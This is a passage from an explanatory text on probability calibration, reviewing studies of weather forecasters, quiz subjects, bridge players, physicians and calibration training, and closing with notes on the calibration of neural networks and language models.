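2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values where the lower one has been too low (a positive total) and the higher one too high (a negative total). Such a pair must exist, because a forecast of 0% can never be too high and a forecast of 100% can never be too low.
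3. Choose between the two at random, giving more weight to the value with the smaller error.

Suppose the total is +2 for 40% and −2 for 50%, so the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between the two forecasts. If it rains, the total for 40% rises to 2.6 or the total for 50% moves to −1.5. If it stays dry, the total for 40% falls to 1.6 or the total for 50% moves to −2.5. Either way, one result of the toss reduces an error and the other increases one by a similar amount. The opponent cannot know the result in advance, so no choice of weather makes the errors build up faster than the 10-point spacing allows. The forecaster can make the remaining error as small as they like by using a finer grid.

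Good calibration therefore does not prove expertise when the assessor gets regular feedback. The result applies less to a diagnostic model that must assess thousands of patients before anyone knows the outcomes, because the method works only by correcting past errors.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) conclude that the Brier score is the right test of expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small. They also show how to gain calibration without losing another forecaster's expertise. The simplest method is to find the past days on which that forecaster gave the same forecast as today, and to forecast rain with the frequency at which it rained on those days. In the long run, this method's Brier score is at least as good as the one the other forecaster would have if perfectly calibrated.

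Calibration still protects users, even when it comes from a procedure that uses no meteorology. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proved that if the usual squared calibration error tends to zero, so does the corresponding error under every bounded proper score. This is equivalent to no long-run regret in any decision with bounded payoffs. Users who act on such forecasts will do no worse in the long run than if they had always taken the same action, but they may miss much that a better forecaster could have told them.

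### Errors that cancel between subgroups

Every measure in this section uses only the forecasts and outcomes, so none can detect errors that cancel among cases with the same forecast. Dawid's example is a forecaster who assumes that each day's weather is independent of the day before. The forecaster's probability of rain is close to the share of rainy days so far. If that share converges, the forecasts will be calibrated even if the assumption is false.

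Suppose it rains on 70% of days that follow a rainy day and 30% of days that follow a dry one. It then rains on 50% of days overall, and the forecasts also converge to 50%.

| Previous day | Days | Forecast | Rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 500 | 50% | 350 (70%) |
| Dry | 500 | 50% | 150 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 500 (50%) |

The ECE, Cutoff Calibration Error and distance from calibration are all zero. Yet a user with a threshold of 60% never prepares for rain, even on days after rain, when the chance is 70%. A user with a threshold of 40% prepares every day, but would do better not to prepare after dry days.

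Under Dawid's rule for selecting days, an analyst can check these two groups separately, because the forecaster already knows the previous day's weather. Machine-learning researchers call calibration within each of many chosen groups *multicalibration*.

An analyst can usefully check only a limited number of groups. In the example, 25 days after rain would be enough to suggest a problem, since a 20-point gap would be about two standard errors. A 5-point gap would take about 400 such days to stand out as clearly. Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely, so it makes sense to choose a few in advance, such as those where the assessor may have ignored something important or where errors would do the most harm.

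## How well calibrated people and systems have proved to be

Weather forecasters are the best-documented example of good calibration. In most other studies, people were overconfident. Physicians' calibration varied with what they were predicting. Some of the published numbers are less certain than they look, because researchers often collected many answers to a few questions or scored short records without allowing for chance variation.

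### Weather forecasters

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 weather predictions, each with a number for how sure he was. Those he rated 5 ("almost certain") came true 98.5% of the time, those rated 4 ("normal probability") 93.8% and those rated 3 ("doubtful") 78.7%. Higher-rated predictions came true more often, but the ratings were not probabilities, so we can't tell whether he was calibrated. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes his record and several later ones in which American forecasters gave probabilities.

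| Forecasts | Number | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City (1951) | 1,095 | Too high over most of the range |
| Wind, cloud, rain and other events (1958) | 12,635 | Better than in Salt Lake City |
| Rain (1962) | 4,138 | Too extreme |
| Rain, Great Falls and Seattle (1974) | 7,188 | Too high |
| Rain, whole country, nearest forecast period (1967–68) | Over 16,800 | Mean absolute error of 3 points |

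The nationwide figures, from the US Weather Bureau, are the most convincing. Their mean absolute error appears to be the same measure as the ECE. Over 16,800 independent forecasts, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who used multiples of 10% would have an ECE of less than one point by chance. The forecasts were not fully independent, because one storm can bring rain to many cities, but even with a quarter as many independent forecasts, the ECE would be less than two points by chance. So some of the three-point error is probably real miscalibration, though too little to change many decisions about whether to carry an umbrella.

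Forecasters who overstate the chance of rain may be hedging. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that people are less likely to complain about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one.

The calibration of a year of rain forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, depended on how rain was defined. It was unclear whether the forecasters had meant to count a trace, which is less than a hundredth of an inch. Their 3,174 six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces counted, but too high if they didn't. Their 2,936 twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces didn't count, but too low if they did.

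Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature. The evidence was more mixed for temperature. In their 1974 study, two forecasters gave probabilities that the next day's high would fall within a certain range, and these were too high throughout, though the record had only 241 forecasts.

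Calibration remained fairly good as forecasters looked further ahead. In the Weather Bureau's data, the mean absolute error rose from three points for the nearest period to five for the third. Yates cites Sanders's finding that forecasts four days ahead were worse than those one day ahead largely because resolution declined. The forecasters became less able to tell wet days from dry ones, but they seem to have known this and moved their probabilities closer to the base rate.

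### General-knowledge questions

Psychologists often test calibration with questions such as whether London or New York is farther north. The subject chooses an answer and gives a probability between 50% and 100% that it is right. An overconfident subject gets fewer answers right than these probabilities imply.

*Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) cites a 1977 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which subjects were 72.4% certain on average but got only 63.8% of their answers right. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, a final report for the US Office of Naval Research, describes an average confidence of 80% with 65% correct as typical. As confidence rises from 50% to 100%, the share of correct answers might rise only from 50% to 80%, which makes the calibration curve too flat, like Assessor A's.

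People are worst calibrated when they are completely certain. Yates and colleagues gave 29 questions to 62 people in China, most of them psychology students. The participants said they were 100% certain of almost half their answers, but about 17% of those answers, roughly 140, were wrong.

The Perceptronics researchers changed the task in several ways to test whether overconfidence was an artefact of the method. Detailed instructions about calibration made no difference, and neither did asking people to sort the questions into piles by how much they knew before giving probabilities. Women were slightly less overconfident than men, but only because they knew slightly less about this set of questions. Predictions of elections and sporting events in the following month showed almost the same overconfidence as answers to general-knowledge questions of similar difficulty.

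People are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Across 16 experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were strongly correlated (0.91), so people recognised harder tests but didn't adjust their confidence enough.

Part of this pattern could come from how researchers classify the questions. If they call a question hard because many people got it wrong, they are selecting cases by outcome, which can make even a calibrated group look overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore made separate hard and easy tests from old questions and gave them to new subjects. The calibration curves were essentially the same as before, so chance errors in the original answers don't fully explain the effect.

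Tests can still contain misleading questions. Many people might confidently say, for example, that potatoes are native to Ireland rather than Bolivia. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that perfect calibration is impossible if a test contains many such questions. An average of 43% correct, worse than guessing, suggests that some tests did. The overconfidence measured in any one study therefore depends partly on who chose the questions and how.

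Knowing a subject well does not seem to improve calibration beyond the effect of making the questions easier. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other subjects. The students answered 76% of each set correctly, and their calibration was about the same on both.

Yates and colleagues compared the Chinese group with 44 American students on the same 29 questions and, in a second study, with 92 Japanese subjects. The median overconfidence was 13 points in China, 7 in the United States and 8 in Japan. But the Chinese group was better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and Brier scores were similar in all three countries.

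Short records bias the reliability scores in this study upward. The median score for individual Americans was 0.056, but pooling all the American answers gave 0.014. With 29 questions and six possible probabilities, a perfectly calibrated person who used all six would average about 0.033 by chance. Subtracting that from 0.056 leaves 0.023, much closer to the pooled figure. Pooling can hide miscalibration, because one person's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence. Still, a reader who compared 0.056 with a score from a longer test would greatly overestimate how badly calibrated these students were.

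People give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate quantities such as the population of a country. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, subjects gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside them.

### Predicting games and political events

Yates's 38 basketball forecasters underestimated home teams' chances of winning by an average of 13.8 percentage points. Only nine beat the base-rate forecaster, and fifteen had worse Brier scores than they would have got by saying 50% for every game.

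The amateur forecasters had little idea of when they were likely to be right. Yates asked them to rate their knowledge of the teams in each game as good, fair or poor, but the ratings had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the forecasts (−0.007 on average). An assessor's claim that a forecast is well informed may therefore be a very poor guide to its accuracy, at least when the assessor is an amateur.

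The bias against home teams is less certain than the reported p-value of less than 0.0001 suggests. The test shows that the result doesn't depend on which people took part, but they all forecast the same 20 games. If home teams had a 51% chance in each game, as the subjects' average forecast implied, they would win 13 or more of the 20 about 15% of the time. To show that people underestimate home teams in general, Yates would have needed many more games.

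Lichtenstein and colleagues' review also reports a study that found much better calibration but has the same weakness. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked 150 Israeli students for the probabilities of 15 possible events, such as a meeting with Mao. The calibration curve for 1,921 forecasts was very close to the diagonal, except at 0% and 100% and for a dip at 70%. This puzzled Lichtenstein and colleagues, because the students were neither foreign-policy experts nor experienced in giving probabilities. Luck may partly explain the result. With about 128 forecasts per event, even a correlation of 0.1 between errors on the same event would mean that the 1,921 forecasts provided only as much information as about 140 independent ones.

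Bridge players forecast similar events repeatedly. Before playing a hand, one side commits to winning a certain number of tricks, its "contract". In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren reported that expert players were almost perfectly calibrated when they gave the probability that a contract would succeed, while amateurs were overconfident. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide to better decisions, cites bridge players, weather forecasters and superforecasters (people with exceptionally good forecasting records) as evidence that good calibration is possible.

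The skill may not extend to other predictions about the same game. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their own results before each session. They were overconfident, even though they received their results after every session, knew how good they were compared with other players, and remembered their past results without bias. Optimism about themselves seems a more likely explanation than ignorance, and it would affect a forecast about one hand much less.

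### Physicians

In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (2009, first published in 1981), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead studied physicians treating patients who might have pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians were poorly calibrated and overestimated the probability of pneumonia. Their judgements still contained useful information, because they recognised which symptoms were more informative and seemed to use the base rate correctly.

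The harm from such overestimation depends on how physicians use their estimates. Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* reports that most physicians seemed to have a cut-off probability above which they acted as if the patient had pneumonia, but the cut-offs differed widely. A physician who overestimates every risk could still make good decisions by using a high cut-off. The error would become dangerous if a colleague with a lower cut-off, or someone following a hospital guideline, took the estimate at face value.

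Berwick and Thibodeau (1983) collected probabilities from 56 paediatricians at different stages of training. The paediatricians estimated how likely 392 chest x-rays were to show pneumonia and how likely 595 throat cultures were to be positive for infection.

| | Chest x-rays | Throat cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 392 | 595 |
| Positive results | 28.6% (about 112) | 32.9% (about 196) |
| Calibration at later stages of training | Better | No regular improvement |
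| Discrimination at later stages of training | Better | No regular improvement |

Sample size probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement on throat cultures, since there were more cultures than x-rays. A sore throat may reveal little about the result of a culture, even to an experienced doctor. That could explain why discrimination didn't improve, but not why calibration didn't, because a paediatrician who gave every child a 33% chance would have been well calibrated without learning anything from the examination.

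The comparison between training stages is imprecise. The full set of x-rays includes just over the 100 events that Riley and colleagues give as the usual minimum for a calibration slope, and each stage has far fewer. Each paediatrician contributed an average of about seven x-rays, too few to measure individual calibration. The study also compared different doctors at each stage instead of following the same doctors through training, so a difference between the groups might not be due to training.

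*Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* compared four types of physician, all of whom appeared reasonably well calibrated when predicting whether patients would survive. The most experienced and expert physicians did best overall, mainly because their probabilities better distinguished patients who survived from those who died.

### Why weather forecasters do well

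Prompt feedback is the most common explanation for good calibration, but it can't be enough by itself. It fits weather forecasters, who learn by the next day whether it rained, and expert bridge players, who see each contract succeed or fail within minutes. But the players in *Unskilled and optimistic* also got prompt results and remained overconfident, and paediatricians were poorly calibrated even though they normally find out the result of a throat culture within days.

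The form of the feedback may affect calibration. A doctor can learn almost nothing from one culture result about whether a 60% estimate was too high. Weather forecasters write down their probabilities, but doctors rarely do, so doctors have no record to compare with outcomes.

Forecasters also answer the same question every day. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain a hundred times a year soon learns what 30% means. General-knowledge questions have little in common with each other, and the share that a person can answer depends on which questions the tester chose. People who assume they will get about three-quarters right, because they usually do, will be overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found this pattern.

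Records of past weather give forecasters a reliable base rate, which they can adjust slightly when they have a little more information. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects had no such starting point when they predicted from charts whether stocks would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time, and they were no more accurate when they were more confident. But the pneumonia study suggests that knowing the base rate isn't enough, since the physicians seemed to use it correctly and still overestimated the probability of pneumonia.

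Incentives could explain that overestimation. Missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary x-ray, so a physician may give a high probability to justify caution. Forecasters who overstated the chance of rain may have done the same. In principle, the decision threshold should account for the harm from errors, and including that harm in the probability as well counts it twice.

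Murphy attributed the accuracy of the 1967–68 forecasts to the forecasters' experience with probabilities and to the fact that the data came from their everyday work. Some of the less accurate forecasts were experimental, or concerned events for which forecasters didn't normally give probabilities. Murphy's explanation is plausible, but experience, feedback, familiar events and good base rates all occur together in weather forecasting, so comparing forecasters with other professions cannot show how much each one contributes.

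### What training changes

In 1958 Joe and Pauline Adams tried to train people to be better calibrated. In each session, subjects judged whether the words in each of 156 pairs were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and gave their confidence in each judgment. Fourteen people saw their own calibration curves after each of five sessions, and by the last session their average calibration error had fallen by 48%. The average error rose by 36% in a control group of six, who saw only how often they had used each level of confidence.

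People can become better calibrated by judging more accurately or by lowering their confidence. Stuart Oskamp's 1962 study examined these separately. Undergraduates used 200 personality-test profiles of hospital patients to judge whether each patient had been admitted for psychiatric or medical reasons. One group then learned simple statistical rules for reading the profiles, while another received feedback on its calibration. Both groups judged the same profiles again after this training.

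| | Taught the rules | Given calibration feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 67% → 73% | 68% → 68% |
| Average confidence | 78% → 78% | 78% → 74% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 17 → 10 points | 15 → 11 points |

The group that learned the rules became better calibrated because it learned enough to justify its confidence. The other group learned nothing about the patients and only lowered its confidence. The two improvements would look alike in a calibration score, but only the first group would have classified more patients correctly. Chance also accounts for some of the remaining error, and can add five or six points to the ECE of one person's 200 judgements.

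Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, ran a longer programme of 11 sessions, each with 200 assessments followed by detailed feedback. Calibration improved considerably, but nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the subjects had used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training.

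The large number of assessments per session was important because feedback from a short test can be wrong, and may even indicate that an overconfident person should be more confident. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated someone who says 20% when the right figure is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. On a 100-question test, this person could have up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated.

Yates noted that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training improved reliability-in-the-small but left resolution about the same. One reason may be that the subjects received detailed explanations of their reliability scores but apparently little or no explanation of resolution. Yates doubted that feedback alone could improve resolution, because telling cases apart better usually requires new information or a new way of using information, such as Oskamp's statistical rules.

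The Perceptronics researchers later gave 500 general-knowledge questions to eight academic experts on confidence, 15 people who had completed the training a year earlier and 12 untrained people. The trained group had kept some of its advantage. Without practice, the experts had largely eliminated their overconfidence on average and were slightly underconfident, but their calibration curves were as flat as those of the untrained group. Knowing that people are overconfident had led them to lower all their probabilities, which corrects calibration in the large, but it had not made them any better at recognising which answers they knew.

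Warning people about overconfidence has generally failed to reduce it. In the studies that the Perceptronics researchers reviewed, asking people to list reasons why their answer might be wrong worked better. It seemed to lower confidence and increase the share of correct answers, perhaps because people noticed mistakes or remembered something relevant. The effect isn't entirely dependable. In one of the project's own experiments, asking for reasons both for and against an answer didn't help.

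Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested that some miscalibration may arise when people convert a feeling of certainty into a number. This would explain why one round of feedback helps so much. Someone who learns that they are right only about 80% of the time when they say "100%" can immediately adjust the numbers they give, but learning when a feeling of certainty is misleading takes longer.

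Short training can also help with forecasts of real events. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, describes a tournament in which 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training took less than half an hour. It modestly improved calibration and accuracy and modestly reduced overconfidence. The study, which the researchers described as exploratory, compared matched groups of students.

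The Behavioural Insights Team compares calibration to physical fitness, in that people can build both through habit, feedback and repetition. The experiments support this for tasks similar to the training, but they give less reason to expect that practice on general-knowledge questions will make a surgeon's or an investor's probabilities reliable.

### Clinical models, neural networks and language models

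Statistical models can be overconfident too, but usually because they overfit. Several of the clinical models in earlier sections had calibration slopes below 1 on new patients, so their calibration curves were too flat, like those of people answering general-knowledge questions. Some of the diabetes models were underconfident instead. These examples are not representative, since researchers chose some of them to illustrate miscalibration.

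A fixed model's probabilities do not adjust when a disease is more common in a new hospital. PsyMetRiC's errors, for example, went in opposite directions in Quebec and the Netherlands. The pneumonia study suggests that physicians, by contrast, can take the local base rate into account, even when their probabilities are too high overall.

Overconfidence in neural networks became widely known in 2017, when Chuan Guo and colleagues tested deep image classifiers. The classifiers' confidence was well above their accuracy, whereas a much smaller network of a 1990s design was well calibrated. Dividing a network's raw scores by a single constant, estimated from images not used in training, removed most of the error. For a yes-or-no forecast, this is logistic recalibration with the intercept fixed at zero. These findings may not apply to later network designs.

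Further training can also damage calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its language model GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before the additional training that turned it into an assistant, and much less well calibrated afterward. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its results are not a guide to current models, but they show that calibration can change between versions of the same model. That is a good reason to collect a new record for each version.

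A record of a system's calibration should specify where the probabilities came from. A language model internally assigns a probability to each possible answer, but it can also write a percentage in its reply, and the two may differ. A doctor who reads "70% likely to be pneumonia" needs the written percentages to be calibrated.

To compare a language model's calibration with that of human forecasters, an analyst needs both sets of forecasts for the same questions, made before the outcomes were known, and a paired comparison like the one between Assessors A and B. Brier scores alone are not enough, because one score can be better than another only because of discrimination, as Assessor A's was.
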